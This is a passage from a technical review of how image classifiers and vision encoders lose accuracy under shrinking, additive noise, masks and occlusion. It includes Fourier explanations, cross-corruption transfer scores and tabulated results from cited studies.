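The added tokens are the same for every picture, so they can't restore detail missing from a particular one. Any accuracy they regain must have been lost to mismatch, which therefore accounts for at least 6% to 15% of the loss at 16 pixels. The rest isn't necessarily due to lost information, because the method can only make small adjustments to a frozen model, and a model trained on small images from the start might regain much more. Retraining won't necessarily show how much can be regained, because it can also reduce accuracy. When Pathak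 and colleagues fine-tuned EVA-CLIP's last four blocks on the generated pictures, without the added tokens, its average retained accuracy at 16 pixels fell from 38% to 31%.

Another experiment with LR-TK0 tested whether the early layers suffer most. With additions throughout the model, EVA-CLIP retained 42.4% of its accuracy at 16 pixels. It retained 41.4% when the additions began after the fifth block, 39.6% after the eighth and 38.4% after the eleventh. This only weakly supports the idea, because a later start also means fewer trainable parameters, and leaving out the first five blocks lowered the result by just 1 percentage point.

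Super-resolution, which uses a neural network to enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail, lowered accuracy. In this comparison, EVA-CLIP's accuracy at 16 pixels was 25.0% with ordinary bicubic enlargement and between 8.8% and 20.9% with five super-resolution methods. Sharp but wrong detail can mislead a classifier more than blur does.

### Questions about shrunken pictures

Multimodal language models answer written questions about pictures, and many accept pictures of any size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 1,200 questions in *Res-Bench*, shrinking each picture to 12 sizes from 1,344 to 112 pixels on the longer side. They did not enlarge the pictures again, so most of the models also received fewer tokens for smaller pictures. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

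GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.7% at the largest image size to 42.3% at the smallest, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, fell from 59.9% to 36.2%. The loss depended heavily on the type of question. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each type. Over the full range of sizes, the line falls from 74% to 72% for questions about the picture as a whole, and from 76% to 30% for reading text. Letters consist of fine detail, so once their strokes merge, they have no coarser outline that a model could use to identify them.

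Li and colleagues also measure instability, as the sum of all changes in accuracy from one size to the next. This measure is hard to interpret because steady improvement also counts as change. MiniCPM-o-2.6 became more accurate or stayed level at every step, so its "instability" of 22.2 points is its total gain in accuracy.

A more useful experiment separates the number of tokens from the amount of detail. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the same questions with four versions of each picture:

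| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shrunk to 224 pixels | 44.5% |
| Shrunk to 224, then given a blank border up to 448 | 44.8% |
| Shrunk to 224, then enlarged to 448 by super-resolution | 47.3% |
| Shrunk only to 448 pixels | 53.2% |

The blank border, which adds tokens but no detail, hardly helped. Real detail added 8.7 points, and super-resolution recovered about a third of that. Super-resolution may have worked here because a 224-pixel picture is missing far less detail than a 16-pixel one. But it also makes the objects larger, and no test used ordinary enlargement, so the benefit may have come from size alone.

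Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model on spatial questions at mixed resolutions raised its average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.8%. Most of the gain was on questions like those in the training data, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7%. Training on similar questions may explain this gain just as well as training on low-resolution images.

### What people recognise at 32 pixels

A small picture that people can recognise contains enough information for recognition, so a classifier that fails on it has room to improve. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008), in *80 million tiny images*, asked six people to sort 585 colour pictures into 15 types of scene, such as kitchen, forest and street. The pictures were between 8 and 256 pixels on a side, and the participants could look as long as they liked. The researchers enlarged the small pictures with bicubic interpolation, because visible blocks make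 recognition harder for people too. Accuracy at 32 by 32 pixels was only 7% lower than at full resolution, but it fell rapidly below that size. Another six people, who saw greyscale versions, needed about 64 by 64 pixels to do as well.

In *How many pixels make an image?*, Torralba (2009) found that people could name four or five objects in a 32-pixel colour scene with 80% accuracy. Searston (2019) gives Torralba's figure for recognising the type of scene at this size as 81.8%. According to the summary in xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), accuracy on outdoor scenes was still 75% at 16 by 16 pixels, and people often did better than chance at 4 by 4.

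The three foundation models in the first accuracy table lost between 23% and 32% of their accuracy at 32 pixels, while people lost 7%. This suggests that mismatch lowers the models' accuracy by much more than LR-TK0 could recover. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the people chose among 15 scene types and the models often had to choose among hundreds of narrower classes. A firm answer would require people and models to label the same small pictures from the same list.

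People also rely heavily on the surroundings. Torralba and colleagues cut some of the smallest recognised objects out of their scenes, and nobody could identify them in isolation. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) hid the object completely, and people named it from the context alone about as accurately as from its low-resolution appearance alone. A few blurred pixels that are probably a monitor when they appear on a desk would be hard to identify on a plain background. Cropping a picture tightly around its object therefore makes a test of resolution loss harder, even if the object keeps the same number of pixels.

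## How additive noise compares with the structured corruptions

Down-up sampling removes an image's fine detail. Additive noise leaves that detail in place but adds random detail at the same scale, so a classifier has to distinguish real detail from noise. Both corruptions mainly affect the same spatial frequencies, yet models that withstand one often do badly on the other.

### Why noise causes errors

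Any image is a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. In photographs, the low-frequency waves that make up large shapes are much stronger than the high-frequency ones that make up fur or grass. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency. Three quarters of all the waves lie in the top octave, so most of the noise does too.

The table compares the variance of noise with that of the idealised 224-pixel photograph used earlier, in which every octave has an equal share.

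| Cycles across the image | Photograph | Noise, σ = 0.1 | Noise, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 to 112 | 0.009 | 0.0075 | 0.030 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.009 | 0.0019 | 0.0075 |
| 14 to 28 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
| Below 14 | 0.035 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

With σ = 0.2, the noise has more than three times the photograph's variance in the top octave of spatial frequency and about the same variance one octave lower. The large shapes are almost unaffected. Real photographs have less fine detail than this idealised one, so noise overwhelms that detail even sooner.

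A filter for fine detail compares neighbouring pixels. In an even blue sky the difference should be zero, but noise with σ = 0.1 creates random differences with a standard deviation of 0.14, which look like texture. For a filter that compares the averages of two blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the standard deviation is only 0.018.

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels by whether the total is positive. If w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel changes the total by a random amount with standard deviation σ · ‖w‖. Fine patterns have little contrast, so a classifier needs large weights to use them, and large weights amplify the noise.

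Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, compare the amount of noise that often changes the label with the smallest adversarial change that does so. Up to a constant, the ratio is

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ · w‖

where the matrix Σ describes how strong the noise is in each direction, scaled to a total variance of 1. For noise of equal strength in every direction, the ratio is √d, where d is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so the noise has to be roughly 390 times as large in total as the smallest adversarial change. The ratio falls when the noise is concentrated where the classifier is looking. If a classifier used only a sixteenth of all frequencies and the noise lay entirely within them, a quarter as much noise would be enough. Franceschi and colleagues extend their analysis to networks whose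 decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image.

### The Fourier analysis

The account of noise in terms of frequencies goes back to Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They wanted to know why training on noisy images helps with noise and blur but makes networks worse at fog and low contrast. Their analysis has four steps:

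1. They measured the average strength of each wave in CIFAR-10 images, then in the change that each corruption makes to them. The images were strongest at low frequencies, and so were the changes from fog and contrast. Noise was equally strong everywhere.
2. They added a single wave to the test images, measured the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial images were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.
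3. They added noise restricted to one range of frequencies, always with the same total strength. With only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. With high frequencies, it made far more.
4. They trained networks behind a fixed filter that removed either the high or the low frequencies from every image.

The table gives the results of the last step for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over five severities.

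| Test images | No filter | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

A network that can't use fine detail does better when fine detail is damaged and worse when the damage is coarse. Removing low frequencies has the opposite effect, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on every corruption.

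Networks use fine detail because it helps them on clean images, even though it also makes them vulnerable. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only the highest frequencies. People could barely see what remained, but the classifiers still got more than 50% right.

A single wave can also do far more damage than noise of the same total strength. On ImageNet, a wave with an average size of about 0.07 per pixel could reduce accuracy below 30%. This wave is slightly weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which spreads its variance over all frequencies. Stripe masks concentrate their error in a few waves, so they should be especially harmful to networks like the one Yin and colleagues tested, but the study didn't include them.

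### Where the account falls short

The Fourier account predicts that training on noise with the same spectrum as fog will help a network classify foggy images. When Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which contain most of the image. Fog also differs from random noise in ways that an average spectrum doesn't measure, such as reducing contrast.

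Filtering out high frequencies also helped surprisingly little against noise. The filter kept only what a 45 by 45 pixel image can hold, which removed about 96% of the noise variance. If noise lowered accuracy only through fine detail, accuracy should have come close to the 70.8% on clean images, but it reached only 49.0%. The network had probably become more sensitive to the finest remaining frequencies, and the loss of contrast from clipping may also have contributed.

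A later study supports the claim that networks are more sensitive to high frequencies. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked 16 networks with adversarial changes that were restricted to low or high frequencies and altered no pixel value by more than 8/255. Accuracy was 53–95% under low-frequency attacks and 2–26% under high-frequency ones. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the difference would be for random noise.

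### Missing detail and false detail

Down-up sampling by a factor of four removes all frequencies above 28 cycles per image, the range that contains about 94% of the noise. Filters for fine detail therefore give almost no response after down-up sampling, whereas noise makes them respond across the whole image, including areas that were originally smooth.

The filtered ResNet-50 shows roughly how much accuracy a model loses from missing detail alone. Training on what were effectively 45-by-45-pixel images reduced its clean accuracy by only 5.4 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 18 points on pixelated images, and filtering recovered 9.6 of them, so at least half of that loss came from mismatch between the training and test images. Some of the recovery may have come from smoothing the benchmark's block edges.

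Shrinking a noisy image and enlarging it again reduces the noise but loses detail. With σ = 0.2, averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to σ = 0.05. In the idealised photograph, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to about 0.021, and most of the remaining error comes from lost detail. A classifier won't necessarily benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that their denoising filter raised ResNet-50's errors.

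### Accuracy at each severity

Which corruption reduces accuracy the most depends on how strong the tester makes each one. The severity scale has much less effect on whether the same models do well under both noise and a structured corruption, because every model gets the same images.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* has results for the first question. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on a list of concepts and chooses the label from those scores, so that a person can check its reasons. The paper tests three such models, all built on the same CLIP encoder and trained only on clean images. The Gaussian noise and motion blur come from the ImageNet-C files. The other corruptions in the table imitate faults in a camera:

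- Sparse occlusion imitates dust or droplets and covers 2%, 5%, 10%, 18% or 30% of the image.
- Patch masking covers the same shares with a large, connected occluder.
- Structured dropout removes pixels in a regular grid, from 1/64 of them to 1/4.
- Row/column dropout removes 2% to 25% of the image's lines and is the closest of these to stripe masking.

The table gives the accuracy of DCBM, whose concepts come from pieces of training images. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 69.8%.

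| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 57% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 14% |
| Row/column dropout | 65% | 60% | 53% | 44% | 35% |
| Sparse occlusion | 63% | 59% | 53% | 46% | 38% |
| Structured dropout | 63% | 60% | 55% | 46% | 38% |
| Patch masking | 65% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 47% |

LF-CBM, which takes its concepts from written names, classified 75.5% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62% under the mildest noise and 9% under the strongest, compared with 70% and 48% under sparse occlusion. At the highest severity, the paper's ten corruptions had the same order of difficulty for all three models. This isn't strong evidence that the order holds for models in general, because these three share an encoder.

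The concept layer is probably not the main reason for the losses. At severity 3, averaged over the ten corruptions, LF-CBM fell from 75.5% to 53.2%, while CLIP without a concept layer fell from 68.3% to 50.7%. The layer does make the explanations unreliable. At severity 5, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model.

The order of difficulty changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at severity 5, DCBM's accuracy was lowest under structured dropout, at 23%, compared with 40% under noise. The noise in the CIFAR-10 files is much weaker, with a squared error of about 0.009 instead of 0.046. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, patch masking at severity 5 reduced DCBM's accuracy from 76% to 16%, a far larger loss than on ImageNet. Telling similar birds apart may depend on a few small features that a patch can hide completely.

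### Comparing corruptions at equal squared error

Matching the corruptions by squared error allows a fairer comparison. The conditions in this table all have a squared error near 0.015.

| Corruption | Squared error | DCBM | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.016 | 14% | 20% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 0.014 | 30% | 40% |
| Random pixel dropout, severity 3 | 0.017 | 35% | 44% |
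| Structured dropout, severity 3 | 0.015 | 55% | 63% |
| Patch masking, severities 2 and 3 | 0.009 and 0.021 | 63% and 60% | 69% and 67% |

Noise still reduces accuracy much more than patches do. Blur reduces it most, because fine detail accounts for so little of a photograph's variance that blur has to remove a great deal of it to produce an error this large. Fog reduces accuracy least relative to its squared error. DCBM's accuracy was about the same in the mildest fog (56%) as under the mildest noise (54%), although the fog had ten times the squared error. This fits the Fourier account, since fog changes mainly low frequencies.

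At severity 3, random dropout removes 7% of pixels and structured dropout removes 6%, but DCBM was 20 points more accurate when the missing pixels formed a regular grid. Yin and colleagues' results with single waves suggest that the grid should do more harm, since it concentrates its error in a few frequencies. The grid may affect CLIP's vision transformer less because it looks much the same in every token. But on CIFAR-10 at severity 5, the grid did more harm, with accuracy at 23% compared with 41% for random dropout. CLIP enlarges these small images sevenfold, so each missing pixel becomes a conspicuous block.

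This study comes closest to comparing the four corruption families on one scale. It includes noise, patches and missing lines, but motion blur only partly substitutes for down-up sampling.

### Do the same models do well on noise and masks?

Malik and colleagues tested the same 16 networks on masks and on ImageNet-C, which helps answer the second question. They focused mainly on state space models, which process an image's tokens in sequence along several paths and keep a running summary. VMamba is one such model, and MambaVision combines the approach with self-attention. The other networks are ResNet-50, vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

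The masking test used a version of PatchDrop with several sizes of square on 5,000 ImageNet images. These must be easier than average, because ResNet-50 got 96.7% of them right without masks. The table gives accuracy with half of each image black, followed by errors on two ImageNet-C corruptions. These errors are relative to ResNet-50's, and lower is better. "T" stands for the smallest version of a network and "B" for the largest.

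| Network | 16-pixel squares | 4-pixel squares | Single pixels | Noise error | Pixelation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70% | 5% | 26% | 52% | 82% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89% | 35% | 47% | 56% | 66% |
| ViT-T | 72% | 1% | 5% | 131% | 52% |
| ViT-B | 89% | 15% | 43% | 30% | 16% |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 12% | 42% | 53% | 65% |
| MambaVision-B | 79% | 10% | 28% | 97% | 59% |
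| Swin-B | 93% | 69% | 31% | 54% | 102% |

The rankings don't agree well. Swin-B was the most accurate of all 16 networks with 16-pixel squares, but it was no better than ResNet-50 on pixelated images. ConvNeXt-T ranked fourth under noise and fourteenth with 16-pixel squares. Rank correlations calculated from the results for all 16 networks show the same pattern:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
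|---|---|
| 16-pixel squares and noise | 0.35 |
| 16-pixel squares and pixelation | −0.14 |
| Noise and pixelation | 0.05 |
| Single pixels and noise | 0.79 |
| Single pixels and 16-pixel squares | 0.42 |

Blacking out single pixels is a form of masking, but it produces much the same ranking of the networks as noise does. Blacking out random single pixels spreads the error over all frequencies, whereas blacking out 16-pixel squares creates coarser errors and leaves whole areas of the picture intact. The size of the damaged spots therefore seems to matter more than whether the tester replaces pixels or adds noise to them.

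However, the frequencies a corruption affects aren't enough to predict a model's robustness to it. Noise and pixelation both affect mainly fine detail, but the models' rankings on the two are practically unrelated. ViT-T had the highest noise error of the 16 networks and the third-lowest pixelation error. The ability to ignore false detail appears to be separate from the ability to classify images that have lost real detail.

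With only 16 networks, the correlations are imprecise. The true value behind 0.35 could be from about −0.2 to 0.7, though 0.79 is too high to be a coincidence. The networks also come from a few families, and Malik and colleagues tested one trained copy of each network. The paper's average errors for MambaVision don't match its figures for the individual corruptions. Leaving out the three MambaVision networks lowers the correlation between 16-pixel squares and noise to 0.10 but barely changes the one between single pixels and noise.

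Differences in clean accuracy can't explain the disagreement, because all the networks except ViT-T and ResNet-50 scored between 81% and 84% on the full ImageNet validation set. Training may explain part of it. Malik and colleagues think ViT-B did so well on ImageNet-C because it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

Square size also affects the networks differently. Swin-B's accuracy fell steadily as the squares got smaller, from 93% with 16-pixel squares to 31% with single pixels. Aligned 4-pixel squares leave half of Swin's small tokens intact, but single pixels damage nearly all of them. ViT-B did worst with 4-pixel squares, which damage nearly all of its 16-pixel tokens and put more of their error into the middle frequencies than single pixels do.

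### CLIP and DINOv2 under mild corruption

Many current systems use a general-purpose encoder that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders under nine corruptions, including Gaussian noise and several kinds of blur. It did not test masks, stripes or down-up sampling.

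They mainly measure how much the embedding changes, not accuracy. They corrupt an image at five evenly spaced strengths, compute an embedding for each version, and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. A radius of 0 means the corruption did not change the embedding, and 1 is the maximum. Testing an encoder this way doesn't require labelled images.

Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy for one encoder from each family. CLIP had no extra training, while DINOv2 had an extra layer trained on labelled images.

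| | Clean accuracy | Drop under noise | Drop under defocus blur | Drop under glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 2.4 points | 8.3 points | 9.4 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 0.9 points | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |

Noise was one of the mildest corruptions in Liu and colleagues' tests, but the hardest in the concept bottleneck study. The main reason is probably the severity scale. Liu and colleagues used σ from 0.02 to 0.10, while ImageNet-C noise starts at 0.08.

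The radius predicted these losses well. Across the nine corruptions, its correlation with the accuracy drop was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2. But the same change in embedding similarity doesn't always reduce accuracy by the same amount. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, sparse occlusion at severity 4 and motion blur at severity 3 both left CLIP's embeddings with an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, but DCBM's accuracy was 46% under the occlusion and 34% under the blur.

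The ranking of encoders by radius also depends on the corruption. Liu and colleagues compared DINOv2 and CLIP models of the same size and found that DINOv2's embeddings changed less under noise but more under defocus blur. For defocus blur, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. However, CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its ResNets under all nine corruptions.

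Larger DINOv2 encoders were more stable than smaller ones, but larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable. This seems to conflict with the results of Pathak and colleagues, in which larger CLIP models kept more of their accuracy on shrunken images. However, the two studies used different corruptions and measures, and a larger model's embedding may move further without changing the predicted class.

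## Whether robustness to one corruption carries over to another

The networks that performed best on noise often performed badly on masks or pixelation. But those networks differed in architecture, size and training data, so we can't tell from their rankings what makes a model robust. A more direct test is to train a single network on one corruption and test it on another. If robustness is a single property, training on noise should also help with covered objects.

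### The overlapping score

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* turns this test into a number. For two corruptions, A and B, the tester:

1. trains three copies of a network with identical settings: one on clean images, one with A applied to half of the images in every batch, and one with B applied to half of them;
2. tests all three copies on clean images, on images with A and on images with B;
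3. computes each copy's retained accuracy R on each corruption;
4. works out how much of the gain from training on a corruption directly also comes from training on the other one.

Write R₀ for the copy trained on clean images, and R_A and R_B for the other two. Training on A then delivers this share of the possible gain on B:

share(A→B) = [R_A(B) − R₀(B)] / [R_B(B) − R₀(B)]

The overlapping score averages the two directions and replaces a negative result with 0:

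O(A, B) = max(0, ½ · [share(A→B) + share(B→A)])

If A and B are the same corruption, both shares are 1 and so is the score. For a less trivial case, suppose that four copies of a network have these retained accuracies (the figures are invented):

| Trained on | Noise | Blur | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Noise | 90% | 65% | 66% |
| Blur | 55% | 90% | 70% |
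| Black square | 42% | 51% | 90% |

Noise training raises retained accuracy on blur by 15 points, compared with 40 for blur training, a share of 0.375. Blur training gains 15 of a possible 50 points on noise, a share of 0.30. The overlap score for noise and blur is the average of the two shares, about 0.34. For noise and the square, noise training's share on the square is −4/20 and square training's share on noise is 2/50. These average −0.08, and a negative average is scored as 0.

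A score of 0 can therefore mean that training on one corruption has no effect on the other or that it does harm. It can even hide a strong effect in one direction, because shares of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel. Reporting both shares avoids this problem.

The score is also unstable for corruptions that an ordinary network already handles well. If the clean-trained copy retains 90% and direct training raises this to 92%, a chance difference of 1 point changes the score by 0.5. On heavily pixelated images, copies of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training seed can vary by more than 1 point.

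### What overlaps in ImageNet-C

The paper computes the score for every pair of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, using every tenth ImageNet class and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. This took thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The two networks gave very similar results. The paper takes this as a sign that the score doesn't depend on the architecture, but it didn't test any transformers.

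The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. They also formed a wider group with the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage texture. This agrees with the Fourier analysis, since these corruptions mainly affect fine detail.

The paper then tries further corruptions, such as shearing and simulated rain, to find any that ImageNet-C fails to cover. Two of them overlapped with none of the 15:

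- "Obstruction" is a square 50 to 120 pixels on a side in a random position, filled with a single random value. It covers 5% to 29% of a 224-pixel image.
- "Border" is a frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the edge of the image, also filled with a single random value. It covers 17% to 64%.

These scores imply that a model can become much more robust on ImageNet-C without getting better at recognising partly covered objects. The paper tests this on an ordinary ResNet-50 and four trained for robustness. SIN+IN training adds copies of the photographs repainted in artistic styles. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each image. ANT trains the classifier against a generator that learns to produce the noise the classifier handles worst. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights.

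The table gives corruption errors, where lower is better and 100 would match AlexNet.

| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven in ImageNet-C | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT lowered the error on noise, blur and pixelation from 81 to 60 but raised the error on obstruction from 63 to 71. DeepAugment improved the most on noise, blur and pixelation but had the highest error on obstruction. AugMix, by contrast, lowered the error on the first group by 15 points and left obstruction unchanged, so a classifier can become more robust to noise and blur without becoming less robust to occlusion.

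Part of the increase in corruption error on obstruction may come from lower clean accuracy, because the metric counts every mistake, including those the model would also make on clean images. Lopes and colleagues report 74.6% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50 with SIN+IN training and 76.4% for their ordinary ResNet-50. A rise of 6 in the corruption error probably corresponds to a drop of 3 or 4 percentage points in accuracy, so the 1.8-point gap in clean accuracy could explain about half of it.

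Another possible reason is that these methods make a network less dependent on fine detail. When a square covers part of an animal, an ordinary network can still use the fur or feathers that remain visible, but a network that relies more on large shapes loses more accuracy if the square interrupts the outline. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and AugMix doesn't fit it well.

### Forty corruptions in six categories

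Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to 40 corruptions. They described each corruption by its 40 overlapping scores and used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar scores. The program increased the number of categories until the average correlation between the scores of corruptions in the same category exceeded 0.5, which happened at six categories.

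Laugros and colleagues named five of the six categories: spatial transformations, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grain artefacts (which include several noises) and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture of corruptions that overlap less with one another, and they expect that including more candidate corruptions would have split it. None of the five named categories consists of occluders.

Laugros and colleagues then checked the categories on 21 models they had not used in the clustering. Fifteen had some special training or design, such as ANT, CutMix, adversarial training or pretraining on a very large image collection, and six were ordinary versions of the same networks. For every pair of corruptions, they calculated the correlation between the models' accuracy drops. The average was 0.67 for pairs in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different ones. At a correlation of 0.67,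 one accuracy drop accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other, compared with 1% at 0.10.

The number six has no special meaning, since a different stopping rule would have produced a different number. Noise and blur overlap in ImageNet-C but fall into separate categories here, so the boundary between kinds of robustness depends on how finely the tester divides them. The 40 corruptions also include some very similar ones, such as Gaussian noise and a simulation of camera sensor noise, which raise the average within categories. All 21 models are convolutional networks.

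The categories help in choosing test corruptions. Laugros and colleagues built thousands of small benchmarks and measured how closely accuracy drops on each one correlated with drops on five sets of naturally different images, including sketches and objects in unusual positions. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67. The average was 0.72 with one corruption from each of the six categories and 0.75 with three from each. ImageNet-C reached no more than 0.70, although it has 15 corruptions.

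### Training with squares and with noise

If noise training doesn't protect against squares, does training with squares protect against noise? Lopes and colleagues compared three methods:

- Cutout covers a random square of each training image with the dataset's mean colour.
- Gaussian training adds noise to the whole image, with a standard deviation drawn anew for each image.
- Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a random square and leaves the rest clean. A very large square makes it almost the same as Gaussian training, and very strong noise makes it resemble Cutout.

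The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many filters in each layer. Errors are relative to ordinary training. The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from the two before it because three of the 15 corruptions are noises.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Error, all corruptions | Error without noises | Implied error on noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
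| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cutout, 12-pixel squares | 96.8% | 127% | 119% | 159% |
| Cutout, 16-pixel squares | 97.0% | 100% | 95% | 120% |
| Gaussian | 94.1% | 89% | 100% | 46% |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 80% | 86% | 55% |

Cutout improved clean accuracy but made the network worse on noisy images. Training with Gaussian noise more than halved the errors on noisy images, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and did not help on average with the other corruptions. Patch Gaussian kept most of the protection against noise, slightly improved clean accuracy and also helped with the other corruptions.

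The harm from Cutout isn't consistent. With another network, Shake-Shake, the implied errors on noise rose by only 1% to 7%. The large difference in the table between 12-pixel and 16-pixel squares also suggests that chance in training affected the results.

On ImageNet, the effects of Cutout were smaller. This table gives results for ResNet-50 on images without the extra JPEG compression.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Pixelation | Fog |
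|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cutout | 76.2% | 102% | 101% | 98% | 103% | 102% |
| Gaussian | 75.6% | 62% | 62% | 95% | 97% | 107% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 59% | 58% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Training on Gaussian noise reduced errors as much on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, as on Gaussian noise itself, but it reduced errors on pixelation by only 3%. The same training can therefore protect against corruptions in the same overlapping group to very different degrees.

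How much clean accuracy falls depends on the network and the strength of the noise. In ResNet-200, a much deeper network, the same mild noise left clean accuracy practically unchanged (78.7% compared with 78.6%), while noise up to twice as strong reduced it to 78.1%.

Lopes and colleagues use a Fourier analysis to explain the advantage of noisy squares. A network trained on noise over the whole image learns to discard fine detail in its early layers. When the noise fills only a square, fine detail elsewhere in the image stays useful, so the early layers keep it and later layers learn not to rely on it too much. In line with this, networks trained with Patch Gaussian classified images containing only high frequencies about as well as ordinary networks did, whereas networks trained with Gaussian noise failed.

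Lopes and colleagues never tested the networks on masked images, so their results don't show how far Cutout protects against masked squares, or whether training on noisy squares protects against occlusion. Patch Gaussian combines the clean accuracy of Cutout with the noise robustness of Gaussian training. Because it trains on noise, it could succeed even if no protection carried over from masked squares to noise.

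### Noise added inside a network

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* approaches the question without training the classifier on corrupted pictures. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small convolutional network on clean images.
2. Show it clean and modified versions of the same images, and record how the modification changes the responses in the second convolutional layer.
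3. Summarise these changes in a covariance matrix, which describes which responses vary and which of them vary together.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point, add random noise with this covariance to their responses, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The later layers learn to ignore variation in the directions that the modification shifts the responses. In the table, "shaped noise" has the covariance for the modification used in the test. "Unshaped noise" has the same average strength but is independent across responses and equally strong in each.

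| Modification | No noise | Unshaped noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square over 36% of the image | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Lower contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Noise with the right shape raised accuracy under a black square by 32 points, while unshaped noise of the same strength did not improve it. The direction in which the noise varies therefore matters a great deal.

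The paper also tests networks on the highest-strength versions of modifications other than the one that shaped their noise. For most pairs, the mismatched noise gave little or no benefit compared with no noise. The benefit was especially specific for black squares, rotation and motion blur. The main exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, which protected well against each other, and brightness and snow, which did so less well.

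With adversarial attacks, by contrast, noise shaped by one attack usually protected against others, and noise shaped by ordinary Gaussian noise protected almost as well. Against a strong attack called AutoPGD, the Gaussian-shaped noise protected better than noise shaped by AutoPGD itself, with 33% accuracy compared with 25%. Small changes spread over all pixels seem to affect the network in similar ways, whether they are random or deliberate.

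These results come from a small network on Fashion-MNIST, where the background is black, so a black square adds no edges unless it touches the clothing. The paper repeats part of the work with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but only with adversarial attacks and without testing whether protection carries over. It does not test down-up sampling.

### Three kinds of robustness

The four corruptions seem to call for three abilities. Noise requires a model to ignore disturbances in individual pixels. Patches and stripes both require it to decide from partial evidence. Down-up sampling requires it to recognise an object from its coarse shape and colours.

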